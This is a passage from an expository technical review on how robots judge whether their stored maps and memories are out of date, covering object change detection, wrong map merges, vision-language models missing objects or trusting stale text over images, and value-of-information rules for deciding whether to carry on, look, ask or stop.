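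Even an unchanged box never matches its drawn picture exactly. The software measures this ordinary mismatch by replaying the original mapping run as if it were a second visit. Nothing has changed in the replay, so every difference must come from the drawing or the sensors. Xu and colleagues also limit how much any one frame can count towards a change, and give less weight to a run of nearly identical views, which deals with POCD's overcounting. In a simulated warehouse, their method had an F1 of 0.84 for replaced objects, compared with 0.20 for an earlier probabilistic method.

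FOCUS subtracts the median mismatch of all objects in view to remove the effect of lighting. If more than half of the objects have changed, the subtraction will also remove part of the real change.

Most tests of such systems, though not Bogenberger's, have measured the quality of the map rather than what a robot does with it. Writing about mobile manipulators in 2026, Qian and colleagues said that how to connect map-quality scores to choosing camera views and moving safely was an open question.

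### Doubt about what an object is

A robot that mislabels a footstool as a box may later report a false change when it labels the footstool correctly. In *Remember with Confidence*, Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone (2026) try to find such doubtful descriptions in advance. Their software has a vision-language model (VLM) describe each object from three views, then turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then calculates the volume that the three vectors span. The vectors for similar descriptions point in nearly the same direction and span little volume, while those for "trash can", "water valve" and "catch basin" span a lot. A larger volume raises the object's uncertainty score, as does low VLM confidence in the descriptions.

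If the score is above a threshold, the software describes up to two more views and merges the results. Each extra view adds log s to the score, where s is small when the new description agrees with the earlier ones, so the score falls whenever s is below 1.

The paper proves a narrower result than the "probabilistic guarantees" in its title suggest. It assumes that s tends to be smaller for better views, meaning those in which the object is large and central, and concludes that a better view is at least as likely as a worse one to lower the score. This conclusion is little more than the assumption restated for s = 1, and it does not give the probability that the score will fall.

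The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the description is true. In one example, a clearer view of a bicycle rack led the VLM to call it a phone booth, yet the uncertainty score fell from 0.891 to 0.822. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the object has since moved either, because the extra views come from frames the robot has already recorded.

In tests on outdoor driving recordings, two extra views brought 92.3 per cent of the doubtful objects below the threshold. Directing the same effort at the objects with the poorest images brought 34.2 per cent below it, and directing it at random brought 5.6 per cent. These percentages measure how well the descriptions agree with each other. Accuracy on questions about what the robot had seen rose much less, from 0.711 to 0.761.

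### Has the room changed, or is the robot in the wrong place?

Almost all of these comparisons assume the robot's position is known, so a position error can look like a change in the room. In one run of POCD's warehouse tests, for example, the score of a box wall dropped after about 400 seconds because the recorded robot positions were inaccurate. The wall had not moved, and its score recovered after more observations.

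The reverse also happens when a robot's landmarks move. In *POV-SLAM*, Qian, Chatrath and colleagues (2023) joined two recordings of the same route through a warehouse, made four months apart. ORB-SLAM3, a widely used SLAM program that assumes a static world, had an average position error of 0.14 m on the first drive and 0.89 m on the second, after pallets and boxes had moved. A robot that misjudges its position by that much may then change map entries that were right.

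A robot that ignores everything movable and relies on the walls may not see enough of them in a cluttered place. Qian and colleagues tested an extreme case, a simulated space with no walls in view and 17 boxes, six of which moved. A program that ignored the movable boxes had an average error of 0.41 m, even when the researchers told it in advance which boxes would move. ORB-SLAM3, which used all 17 boxes, had an error of 0.14 m.

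POV-SLAM estimates the robot's position and the objects' consistency together by alternating between two steps. First, it uses its current guess of the position and POCD's two explanations to calculate how likely each object is to have stayed put. Then it recalculates the position, relying on the objects that have probably not moved. Repeating these steps improves both estimates.

Suppose the soup robot sees four objects in the hallway. Three appear 20 cm to the right of their mapped places, and the fourth appears 35 cm to the left. If the robot's estimate of its own position is off by 20 cm, the first three match the map and only the fourth has moved, by 55 cm, so this explanation needs one moved object instead of four.

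In a simulation, POV-SLAM correctly located the robot even though six of ten objects had moved. All ten objects' scores fell during the first rounds because the initial position estimate was slightly wrong. The scores of the four unmoved objects then recovered, and the estimate was correct after six rounds. The method worked because the four unmoved objects were all consistent with the same robot position, while the other six had moved in different directions.

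If all six had moved the same way by the same distance, the software would have classified them as still and the other four as moved, because the camera readings are the same in both cases. This could happen at home if someone drags a rug with a table and chairs on it. The robot then needs other evidence, such as its wheel measurements. Qian and colleagues' method also requires a good starting position, which a robot can get from its charging station, and some recognisable objects that have not moved.

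On the second warehouse drive, POV-SLAM roughly halved ORB-SLAM3's error, from 0.89 m to 0.46 m. On the first drive its error was larger, at 0.26 m against ORB-SLAM3's 0.14 m, so allowing for change reduces accuracy when little has changed. An error of 0.46 m would be far too large for a robot in a hallway a metre wide, though the test left out the wheel and motion sensors that a household robot would use.

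### Undoing a wrong merge

A bigger mistake about position can make a robot merge two maps in the wrong place. Suppose someone switches the robot off, carries it upstairs and switches it on again. It starts a new map, and when it recognises a place from the old map, it merges the two. But if the upstairs hallway looks like the downstairs one, it may merge the maps of two different floors as if they were the same floor.

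Holoch and colleagues, who work at Bosch, describe two signs of a wrong merge. The robot may find a better match later, so that one room seems to exist in two places. Or its readings may contradict the merged map, often with walls crossing at odd angles. The researchers concentrated on contradictions, because the robot can check for them using only the part of the map around it. With the grid comparison described earlier, the measure is

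r = contradictory cells / cells that both grids cover

If r passes a threshold, the robot undoes the merge. It restores the old map from a backup made just before the merge, removes the old map's data from the current map, and recalculates what is left. It keeps what it has mapped since it was switched on.

The researchers tested this on 1,550 pairs of recordings from homes, offices and a university building, 739 of which had a wrong merge. When one wrong merge and one correct merge were picked at random, r was higher for the wrong one about 97 per cent of the time in the homes and offices, and 99 per cent of the time at the university. The test used the highest value r reached during the recording, so it doesn't show how long a robot would drive on a bad map before detecting the error.

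Some wrong merges produce few contradictions, for example when a symmetrical space is merged back to front. Real changes to a room can also produce enough contradictions to undo a correct merge. Checking where the contradictions are should help distinguish a changed room from a wrong merge, because the walls still match after furniture is rearranged but usually don't after a wrong merge.

### One moved object or a rearranged room

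Once the robot has ruled out a position error, it has to decide how far to trust the rest of the map. The object-level systems described here keep a separate score for each object, so finding the sofa out of place doesn't change the score of the armchair beside it. But people often move several things at once when they clean, redecorate or have guests, so one moved object is some evidence that others have moved too.

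Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that someone has rearranged the room since the robot's last visit. If so, each object has a 60 per cent chance of having moved. If not, each has a 5 per cent chance. When the robot finds one object moved, the probability of a rearrangement becomes

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.39

If a second object has moved as well, the probability rises to 0.88. The same calculation gives the chance that the next object the robot checks will be out of place:

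| What the robot has found | Chance that the room was rearranged | Chance that the next object has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing checked yet | 5% | 8% |
| One object, in place | 2% | 6% |
| One object, moved | 39% | 26% |
| Two objects, one of them moved | 21% | 17% |
| Two objects, both moved | 88% | 54% |

If the first object the robot checks has moved, it makes sense to check a second. The check is quick, and the result will either lower the probability to 21 per cent or raise it to 88 per cent. If both objects have moved, the robot should re-survey the room. Suppose eight objects remain, a look at each takes 10 seconds and a re-survey takes a minute. The robot can expect about four of the eight to be out of place, and checking them all individually would take 80 seconds. A re-survey would also find things that have no map entry, such as a laundry basket.

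These figures depend heavily on what has moved. A hallway chair that people move every 10 days has an even chance of being out of place after a week even if nobody has rearranged the room, so finding it moved raises the probability of a rearrangement only from 5 to 8 per cent. Finding that a sofa people move every two years has moved raises that probability to about 76 per cent. To find out whether the room has been rearranged, the robot should therefore check something heavy first.

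Detector errors weaken the evidence. If the detector wrongly reports 5 per cent of unmoved objects as moved, the 39 per cent in the table falls to 25 per cent and the 88 per cent to 68 per cent. These figures still assume that errors are independent, but a detector may miss the same glass table every time it looks. They also assume that objects move independently. If someone pushed four dining chairs aside to sweep the floor, the chairs are closer to one piece of evidence than four.

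A robot can start a re-survey from its old map. After people rearranged the box walls in the warehouse, Qian and colleagues ran POCD once with the old map and once with none. Much of the old map was wrong at first, but it already included the fences, which had not moved. By the end, the updated map covered about as much of the real scene as the one built from scratch, with slightly more errors in areas that the robot had not revisited. Bogenberger and colleagues found something similar around the objects they had moved. In the single office, 71.2 per cent of the occupied cubes were right in the updated map and 74.1 per cent in a map rebuilt from scratch. In the two offices and hallway, the figures were 38.0 and 40.0 per cent, so even the rebuilt map got most of those cubes wrong.

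The robot should correct its position before it re-surveys, because surveying from the wrong position would put errors into every map entry it updates. It can also limit the re-survey to the space it needs. A rearranged hallway gives it less reason to doubt its map of the kitchen, and the soup robot only needs to know the way to the bedroom. If it looks down the hallway before picking up the bowl, it can do any re-survey with an empty tray.

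## When memory and perception disagree

Suppose the soup robot's map shows a chair 3 m past the kitchen door, but its camera software doesn't detect one there. Either someone has moved the chair or the software has missed it. If the robot deletes the entry while the chair is still there, it may plan a path through the chair. It can also make the opposite error and keep an outdated entry despite what its camera shows, such as a patch of floor marked "free" where someone has left a laundry basket.

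The consistency scores in the previous section guard against hasty deletion by requiring several readings to agree. This works only if later readings can correct the first one, which they often can't when they come from VLMs.

### Missing an object in plain view

*Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, checked images from Spot's four fixed cameras for the object the robot was looking for. The software accepted a sighting only if the model gave it a confidence of at least 0.85, cited direct visual evidence and matched the object to its description.

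The researchers took 256 images while looking for a blue office chair, a red stool, an orange traffic cone and a person. A human viewer could see the target in 63 of them. The VLM missed it in 21 of those 63 and never reported it in the other 193. A sighting was therefore strong evidence that the object was there, but no sighting was only weak evidence that it was absent.

The VLM missed the chair in 10 of 15 images and the stool in 10 of 16, but the person in only 1 of 16 and the cone in none of 16. Poor views explain only some of these misses, since the VLM also missed 29 per cent of the targets that were in clear view. Asking for a broader category, such as "the chair" instead of the blue office chair, recovered 11 of the 21 misses, but the VLM then accepted a different chair in one image. That mistake matters if the robot has to fetch a particular chair, but not if it only has to avoid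 chairs.

### What a miss is worth

Suppose the robot starts with a 90 per cent probability that the chair is in place. If the detector misses a third of the chairs that are there and never reports one that has gone, the probability after one miss is

(0.9 × 1/3) / (0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.75

This is the persistence filter's formula for a miss, with P_M at 1/3 and P_F at 0. The chair is still probably there.

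The effect of a miss depends heavily on the object. The robot misses the blue chair two-thirds of the time, so one miss lowers the probability that the chair is still there only to 0.86. It never missed the cone in 16 images, but that is too few to show that the true miss rate is zero. If the rate is 5 per cent, one miss lowers the probability to 0.31. A robot that uses the same average miss rate for everything will remove chairs from its map too quickly and cones too slowly.

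Suppose the robot looks six times and misses the chair every time. If the looks are independent, each miss divides the odds that the chair is there by three. The odds fall from 9 to 1 in favour to 81 to 1 against, a probability of about 1 per cent, so the robot would confidently delete the entry.

### Six misses from the same place

To test whether repeated looks are independent, Shrote and colleagues chose eight viewpoints from which a person could see the target, and had Spot leave and return to each one six times. In 36 of 40 pairs of successive visits, the VLM gave the same answer both times. Independent looks with the same overall miss rate would have agreed about half the time. The VLM missed the target 87 per cent of the time after a miss, but only 6 per cent of the time after a detection. The researchers picked the viewpoints deliberately, so these figures don't describe a random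 tour of a building.

They then removed the objects and repeated the visits. The VLM correctly reported nothing on all 48. But its answers for the three chair viewpoints were the same as before, with six reports of nothing when the chair was in plain view and six when it was gone. No formula that uses only these answers can tell the two situations apart.

A simple model shows why the 1 per cent figure is wrong. Suppose the detector always misses the chair from 30 per cent of viewpoints (blind spots) and misses it 5 per cent of the time from the rest. The overall miss rate is still about a third, and one miss still lowers the probability that the chair is there from 0.90 to 0.75. But six misses in a row from one place lower it only to 0.73. The last five misses make it almost certain that either the robot is at a blind spot or the chair has gone, but barely help to decide which.

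Researchers had studied this problem with older detectors. Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, treated each new look as partly a repeat of the nearest earlier one. In their simplest model, the independent share of a look, α, rises in proportion to the distance between the two viewpoints. It is 0 at the same spot and 1 at 3 m or more, a distance they chose for detecting doors. If the probability before the look is p, a miss changes it to

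p × [α × P(miss if present)/P(miss) + (1 − α)]

where P(miss) is the overall chance of a miss, whether or not the object is there. Suppose one miss has left the chair's probability at 0.75. A second miss from the same spot leaves it there, one from 1.5 m away lowers it to 0.63, and one from 3 m away lowers it to 0.50, just as an independent look would. It is therefore usually worth moving before looking again.

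Moving doesn't always help, though. Shrote and colleagues replayed their images with a rule that counted misses as separate evidence only if the viewpoints were at least 0.5 m or 20 degrees apart. The rule rejected every stale memory, but it also rejected 18 of 48 correct ones, and all 18 were of the blue chair. The VLM seems to have had trouble with the chair itself, not just with particular viewpoints. Rewording the request without broadening it recovered none of the 18. They also gave the VLM an earlier picture in which it had recognised the target and asked whether the current image contained the same object. It missed the match in all 12 comparisons where the target was present.

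### Checking that the object was in view

Like Canh and colleagues' method, *PBD-AG* (Bao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counts a failed detection against an object only if the object should have been in view, which it checks with a depth camera. It projects points from the object's stored 3D box into the current image and treats a point as visible if it is within range and no surface is more than 15 cm in front of it. If fewer than two points are visible, the failed detection leaves the object's probability unchanged.

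Bao and colleagues tested the rule on recorded sequences from a simulated hotel suite, in which objects appeared, moved and vanished. With the visibility check, the map listed objects as absent in 1.4 per cent of the cases where they were present, compared with 26.2 per cent without it.

The check can't help with the blue chair, which was in plain view. In Bao and colleagues' system, each visible miss roughly halves the odds that an object is there. The map drops the object when its probability reaches 0.12 or less after at least three such misses. Six misses take an object that starts at 0.90 to just under 0.12, but one that starts at 0.95 only to 0.22. When Shrote and colleagues applied an adapted version to their own eight viewpoints, the starting probability decided the result:

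| Rule | Correct memories kept | Stale memories dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Drop after 1 to 3 misses | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Drop after 4 or 5 misses | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Drop after 6 misses | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Adapted from Bao and colleagues, starting at 0.90 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Adapted from Bao and colleagues, starting at 0.95 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The last row looks safe for correct memories only because the test stopped after six looks. With the published settings, two more misses would have dropped the chair there too.

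### True, but not worth acting on

Shrote and colleagues respond by separating the question of whether the object is still there from the question of whether the robot should still go to the remembered place. Their software addresses only the second. A memory starts as "active", which means the robot may drive straight to that place. One failed check makes the memory "suspect", and another from a sufficiently different viewpoint makes it "dormant". Failed checks within 15 cm and 7.5 degrees of each other count as one.

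The robot doesn't drive to a suspect or dormant location based on the memory, but it doesn't record the object as gone either. It searches elsewhere, choosing among the edges of the explored area that the VLM ranks as most promising. A later confirmed sighting makes the memory active again.

Keeping the old record makes sense because it can remain true of the past after it no longer describes the present. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems for robots, gives the example of a mug that a robot sees first in one place and later in another. The first sighting is still a fact about where the mug was, but it no longer shows where the mug is. *PACMI* (2026) makes the same distinction for software agents that store their memories as text. A household robot also needs such records to estimate how often people move each object.

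Shrote and colleagues' rule is weak because it stops the robot from acting on a memory after the first miss. The rule counts later misses carefully to change the label from suspect to dormant, but the robot can't drive to the remembered location under either label. With a miss rate of two-thirds, a single check would usually demote a correct memory of the blue chair. This does less harm than deleting the memory, which can still recover, but the robot may search the rest of the building for a chair that is where the map shows it.

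The test of the rule was limited and did not measure that drawback. The researchers removed the red stool, had Spot fail to find it once, and compared the robot's next choice from three starting points. A version that kept no record of failed checks between tasks chose the stool's old location all three times, and the new version never did. But the stool really was gone, and all three trials relied on the same failed check. The result also follows almost directly from the rule, which bars the robot from choosing a suspect location.

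These trials ended as soon as the robot chose a destination. In the wider experiment, an operator drove Spot by remote control on long journeys. The study therefore shows that the rule changes where the robot decides to go, but not that it helps the robot find objects faster or more often.

Whether a robot should act on a memory also depends on its task. Shrote and colleagues' robot was deciding where to search, whereas the soup robot mainly needs to know what to avoid. If there is a 75 per cent chance that the chair is still in the hallway, the soup robot should steer around the chair's mapped position, even if a robot sent to fetch a chair would now try elsewhere. Withdrawing the map entry for both tasks could make the soup robot drive into a chair that its camera had overlooked. Before treating the spot as clear, the robot needs better evidence than the camera's failure to detect the chair,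 such as depth readings that show bare floor where the chair should be.

### Trusting the map over the current view

A robot makes the opposite error when it follows the map despite having the right information in front of it. *When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) studies this with SpatialSTALE, a version of the game FrozenLake. An agent has 50 moves to cross an 8-by-8 grid of ice from one corner to the opposite one. About a quarter of the squares are holes, and stepping into one ends the run and counts as a death.

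The agent's memory has one sentence for each of the 64 squares, describing it as safe ice or a dangerous hole. All the sentences are correct at first. The researchers then turn some ice into holes and some holes into ice, but leave a safe route to the goal.

A language model chooses every move, and it always receives the whole current grid. Sun and Zhang compared runs in which it also received the old memory unfiltered, a filtered version or no memory. The same model filters the memory by comparing it with the current grid, ten entries at a time, and removing the entries it judges stale. The table shows the share of runs that ended in death. In these runs, the researchers changed clusters of squares, which made about 14 per cent of the memory stale, and gave the model the grid as text. Each figure comes from 250 runs.

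| Model | Unfiltered memory | Filtered memory | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 32% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 31% | 30% |
| GLM-5.1 | 22% | 10% | 2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12% | 10% | 8% |

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did worst. With unfiltered memory, its fatal runs averaged 8.5 moves, versus 14.5 for successful ones, so it was walking into holes early. In one run, the memory still listed a square as safe after it had become a hole, and the model stepped into it on the ninth move. After the filter removed that entry, the model went around the hole on the same grid and reached the goal.

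Stale memory did little harm to Qwen3.6-Plus's performance. Model age can't fully explain this, because GLM-5.1 is also much newer than GPT-4o, and its death rate rose from 2 to 22 per cent.

In this setting, all four models were safest with no memory, which is not surprising because the current grid already showed everything a correct memory could have contained. SpatialSTALE tests whether a model follows an old memory over a current observation, but not whether it can decide when to look, because the model gets a complete new observation before every move. A robot in a hallway needs its map for the places it can't see, and this test doesn't measure what the robot would lose by discarding it. The memory entries also had no dates or probabilities, so nothing in them distinguished a recent sighting from an old one.

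Filtering did not make GPT-4o safe. Sun and Zhang also tried a perfect filter, which removed exactly the stale entries, and found no detectable improvement over the model's own filtering. Even with the misleading entry gone, the model sometimes stepped into a hole that the current grid clearly marked. An ordinary path planner would not make this mistake on a fully visible grid with a safe route. This is a reason to have such a planner choose a robot's route, even if a VLM helps check the map.

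### Finding stale entries in text and in images

Sun and Zhang also measured how well the models found stale entries, using the F1 score from the previous section. Its two parts are precision (here, the share of flagged entries that are stale) and recall (the share of stale entries that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 9 of the 64 entries are stale, and a model flags 10 entries, 8 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.80, its recall is 0.89 and its F1 is 0.84. A model that flagged nothing would classify 55 of the 64 entries correctly, or 86 per cent, but its F1 would be 0. F1 is therefore more useful than accuracy when few entries are stale.

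When the grid was text, all four models in the table had an average F1 above 0.88. When the same grid was a coloured picture with a coordinate printed on each square, Qwen3.6-Plus still scored 0.89, so the picture was readable. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell by 0.13, GPT-4o's fell by 0.60, and GLM-5.1's fell to 0.07.

GLM-5.1's answers hardly depended on the picture. It flagged 4.5 per cent of the "safe" entries where the square was now a hole, and 5.0 per cent of those where it was still ice. In one case it described a dark hole as light blue ice, in agreement with the memory. It gave every answer a confidence of 1.0, so a robot can't use the model's stated confidence to catch such errors. GPT-4o's failures were more useful, because in about 30 per cent of its answers on one set of pictures it wrote that it could not reliably read the grid, and a robot could respond to that by looking again.

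Sun and Zhang conclude that GLM-5.1 could recognise the squares but relied on the memory instead. Their results don't settle this, because a model that could not read the squares and relied on the text would give the same pattern of answers. To tell the two explanations apart, they would have to test the model on the picture alone.

### Why a sentence can outweigh a picture

*Words or Vision* (2025) reported that VLMs tend to follow text when it conflicts with an image, and called this "blind faith in text". The effect was stronger when the text came before the image. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) tested each source separately to look for the reason.

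They gave four small VLMs questions for which a passage and a picture supported different answers. For instance, the passage might describe a grey sky while the picture showed a blue one. They measured how strongly each model favoured either answer with the text alone, the picture alone, neither and both. They also blurred the pictures and replaced words in the passages to make each source less reliable. The models' preferences with both sources roughly followed the formula

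s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

Here s is the log-odds of the text's answer over the picture's. The evidence from the text is e_T and from the picture e_V, each measured with that source alone. The two β values are the weights the model gives them, and π₀ is its preference without either source. The formula explained 69 to 86 per cent of the variation in preferences, including for combinations of blur and replaced words the researchers had not used to fit the weights.

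With clean inputs, the text provided 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the picture, probably because the text stated the answer while the model had to interpret the picture. Two of the four models gave more weight to pictures, but strong enough text evidence could still outweigh the picture.

Suppose the soup robot's VLM receives a map entry that reads "the hallway floor is clear" and a picture of a laundry basket on that floor. Let the evidence for "clear" be 3 from the text and −1.5 from the picture, with weights of 0.6 for text and 1 for pictures, and no prior preference. Then s is 0.3, and the VLM answers "clear" with a probability of 57 per cent. If steam from the bowl halves the picture's evidence, the probability rises to 74 per cent.

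A plain sentence like this is also the same whether the robot saw the floor a minute ago or a week ago. A designer could add the entry's age and probability, or have the VLM describe the picture before giving it the map entry. Both seem sensible, but these experiments did not test them.

Models can also ignore new evidence when they work from text alone. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studied language models doing simulated household tasks. In one example, the agent reads that there is a knife on the table and then keeps searching for a knife. The researchers examined 100 such cases by asking the model yes-or-no questions about the fact it had neglected and measuring how strongly it favoured each answer. The new observation moved the model slightly towards the right answer, but on average it still favoured the wrong one. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia.

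Their remedy makes the agent write down what it expects to observe, compare that with the actual observation, and update a written summary of the situation. This raised success rates in every setting they tested. The gains were about 1 to 8 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2, which only received new instructions, and up to 32 points for small models that the researchers trained to follow these steps. The change detectors in the previous section already include such a comparison.

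The problem appears to be worse with images. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) let models explore simulated rooms, then moved or turned some of the objects. Models often kept the old coordinates even after observing the new arrangement, and those working from images did this much more often than those working from text.

### When a partly stale memory still helps

In SpatialSTALE, the agent can see the whole grid, so discarding the memory looks like a good option. *MemTransfer* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested a VLM-controlled robot that could see only what was in front of it. The robot had to find items in a simulated warehouse, with or without records of earlier successful trips. The researchers blocked a passage that at least one of those trips had used and left another route open.

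Without history, the robot completed 10 per cent of its errands. It completed 28 per cent with full records of the earlier trips and 37 per cent with short extracts chosen to match its current view. The records helped even though part of the route was out of date, presumably because the items were still where the earlier trips had found them.

The robot was much worse at recovering from the outdated part of its stored history. With either kind of trip record, it completed only about 30 per cent of the errands in which it tried to enter the blocked passage. A written summary of the warehouse helped less than the trip records. With it, the robot tried to enter the blocked passage in 80 per cent of runs, compared with 65 per cent without any history, and completed 17 per cent of its errands overall. The robot could not correct its stored history during a run, even after finding the passage blocked.

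A mistake in this warehouse wasted one move out of 200, whereas on the ice grid it ended the run. The soup robot has the same limited view as the warehouse robot, but its mistakes can be much more serious. If it sees a basket in the hallway, it should stop treating that patch of floor as free but keep the rest of the map, which it still needs to find the bedroom.

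## Choosing whether to carry on, look, ask or stop

The soup robot can use the age of its map and its recent sightings to estimate the probability p that something blocks the hallway. Its choice depends on p, the damage a collision would do, and the delay or trouble that a look, a question or a halt would cause. For example, a 5 per cent chance of a laundry basket may justify a two-second look, but not one that requires the robot to go back and put down the tray.

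### The value of information

The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome from deciding after an observation instead of before it. Shani (2024), in *Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning*, gives the example of a robot crossing ground that may be unstable. It can scan the ground first and then drive fast over the stable parts, or skip the scan and drive slowly everywhere. The better choice depends on how likely unstable ground is, how long the scan takes and how bad the consequences of crossing an unstable patch are.

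As a formula, the value of an observation is

(expected cost of the best action now) − (expected cost of the best action after the observation)

where the second term is an average over everything the robot might observe. The formula leaves out the cost of the observation itself. Its result is never negative, because the robot can always ignore what it sees and do what it would have done anyway. It is zero if the robot would do the same thing whatever it saw.

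The robot should look only if some possible result would change its action and the expected benefit of looking outweighs its drawbacks. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to work on decision theory by Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966).

### The blocked hallway in numbers

Suppose hitting an obstacle has a penalty of 60 and stopping has a penalty of 20. Looking has a penalty of 4, catches 90 per cent of blockages and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of clear hallways. The robot stops after any alarm. Asking has a penalty of 6 and always gets a correct answer. The penalties for real questions and halts are less predictable. The units are arbitrary, so doubling every penalty would not change the decisions.

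If the robot carries on, the penalty is 60 when something blocks the hallway and 0 otherwise, so the expected penalty is 60p. If it stops, the penalty is 20 whether or not the hallway is blocked. If it asks, it incurs a penalty of 6 for the question and then stops only if the hallway is blocked, so the expected penalty is 6 + 20p.

Looking takes a little more work. When something blocks the hallway, the robot sees it nine times in ten and pays 20 to stop. One time in ten it misses the obstacle and pays 60. When the hallway is clear, the robot pays 20 for a needless stop one time in twenty. The expected cost is

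4 + p(0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60) + (1 − p)(0.05 × 20) = 5 + 23p

The table gives the expected cost of each choice at four values of p.

| Chance of a blockage | Carry on | Look | Ask | Stop | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 20 | Carry on |
| 0.25 | 15.0 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 20 | Look |
| 0.50 | 30.0 | 16.5 | 16.0 | 20 | Ask |
| 0.80 | 48.0 | 23.4 | 22.0 | 20 | Stop |

The best choice changes where neighbouring formulas are equal. The formulas for carrying on and looking are equal when 60p = 5 + 23p, which gives p = 5/37, or 0.135. Those for looking and asking are equal at 0.33, and those for asking and stopping at 0.70. The robot should therefore carry on when p is below 0.135, look between 0.135 and 0.33, ask between 0.33 and 0.70, and stop above 0.70. In the earlier laundry basket example, the chance of a blocked hallway after a week was 0.05, so the robot should carry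 on.

These figures illustrate both parts of the rule. At p = 0.02, an alarm would raise the probability of a blockage only to 0.27. The expected loss from carrying on would then be 16, still less than the loss from stopping, so the look is worthless because the robot should carry on whatever it sees. At p = 0.08, an alarm would raise the probability to 0.61, and the robot should stop. The look can now change the action, but it reduces the expected loss by only 2 and adds a loss of 4 itself. At p = 0.25, the reduction is 8.25, well above the 4 that looking adds, so the robot should look. Above p = 0.83, the look is worthless again because the robot should stop even after an all-clear.

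Now suppose the soup is hotter, which doubles the penalty for a collision to 120. The expected penalty is then 120p for carrying on and 5 + 29p for looking, so the robot starts looking at p = 0.055 instead of 0.135. It also switches from looking to asking at 0.11 instead of 0.33, because hitting an obstacle that the camera missed now does more harm. The threshold between asking and stopping stays at 0.70, since neither a correct answer nor a halt leads to a collision.

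### Uncertainty that doesn't matter

Many systems look or ask to reduce uncertainty, which is a different goal. Suppose the hallway chair is equally likely to be against the left or right wall, and the robot can drive down the middle either way. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, is 1 bit for the chair, the maximum for a question with two answers. It is only 0.61 bits for a basket that blocks the hallway with probability 0.15. A robot that goes by entropy would check the chair first, though the answer can't affect its route. By the figures above, only the basket is worth checking, and by a narrow margin.

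*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that works this way. The robot asks its human partner a question whenever the entropy over the partner's possible goals exceeds a scaled penalty for interrupting. The formula doesn't account for whether the answer would change the robot's next action, so the robot may interrupt someone to distinguish two goals that begin with the same step.

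Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant, REVOIR, that uses the value of information instead. A language model proposes several things the user might want. For each one, REVOIR simulates the user's answer to a question, works out what it would do next, and scores the result. It asks only if asking still scores higher than acting at once after subtracting a penalty for the question. They tested it on ADAPT, a benchmark in which an assistant plans household tasks to suit a user's unstated preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent of the preferences. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent with about a fifth as many questions. It also did slightly better than an assistant that always asked. A language model played the user in these tests, so they don't show how real people would respond.

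REVOIR also asked less often when the user could easily correct a mistake afterwards, because acting then provides information too. If a robot brings the wrong book, its owner can send it back for the right one. A robot that spills a bowl of soup because the hallway was blocked also learns about the blockage, but too late to prevent the spill.

How much a robot gains from looking also depends on which sensor it uses. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, simulated a robot arm that dropped objects because its grip was weak, the object was heavy or the surface was slippery. Their best camera-based classifier identified the cause 55 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for one that used force readings from the wrist and gripper. Part of this gap arose because the simulator's images didn't show weight or friction. Still, a robot would gain very little from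 taking a second picture after dropping something, but could avoid asking anyone by reading its own wrist sensor.

Predicting what a look will reveal is hard in practice. The review *Active Visual Perception* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging an observation by its expected effect on the task as well as by the resources it uses. It also warns that a viewpoint that seems likely to provide useful evidence can turn out to be unreachable. The 90 per cent detection rate in the hallway example assumes that the robot can reach a place where it can see the floor.

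### When the robot has seen enough

A robot that has started looking also needs a rule for when to stop looking. In *When to Make a Decision*, da Silva Barros, Kerzel and colleagues (2026) propose task-sufficiency, meaning that the robot should stop gathering information once it knows enough for the task, even if it doesn't understand the whole scene. Their example is a robot asked to collect all the mugs in a room. It sees two on a table, but there may be more behind a vase or in a closet. If it acts too soon, it will leave mugs behind, and if it keeps exploring, it wastes time.

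Da Silva Barros and colleagues propose a single loop that chooses among exploring, inspecting an object, asking the user and doing the task. The robot inspects an object more closely when it has low confidence in what the object is. It asks the user when there are several similar candidates or the instruction is unclear. When its confidence passes a set threshold, it does the task. This is a plan for a system, and they have not yet reported any results.

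The weak part of this design is its fixed confidence threshold. In the hallway example, a robot that is 87 per cent confident the floor is clear should act if the penalty for a collision is 60, but not if it is 120. Using the value of information instead gives a threshold that depends on the stakes. The robot should stop looking and asking when no further look or question has an expected benefit greater than its own penalty.

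Suppose p is 0.25 and the robot looks. If it sees a clear floor, p falls to 0.03, and carrying on has an expected loss of about 2, less than that of any further check. If it gets an alarm, p rises to 0.86, and stopping has the lowest expected loss of all the options, including asking and looking again. One look is therefore enough in either case. The robot may still not know whether the object in the hallway is a basket or a box, but it doesn't need to know that to deliver soup.

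When a robot can stop looking depends on its task. The soup robot can stop once it has seen one clear strip of floor wide enough to drive along. A robot looking for "all the mugs" has no such stopping point, because each closed cupboard might hold another. It has to weigh the chance of a mug in the next cupboard, and how much it would matter to leave it behind, against the effort of opening the door.

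### Planning several steps ahead

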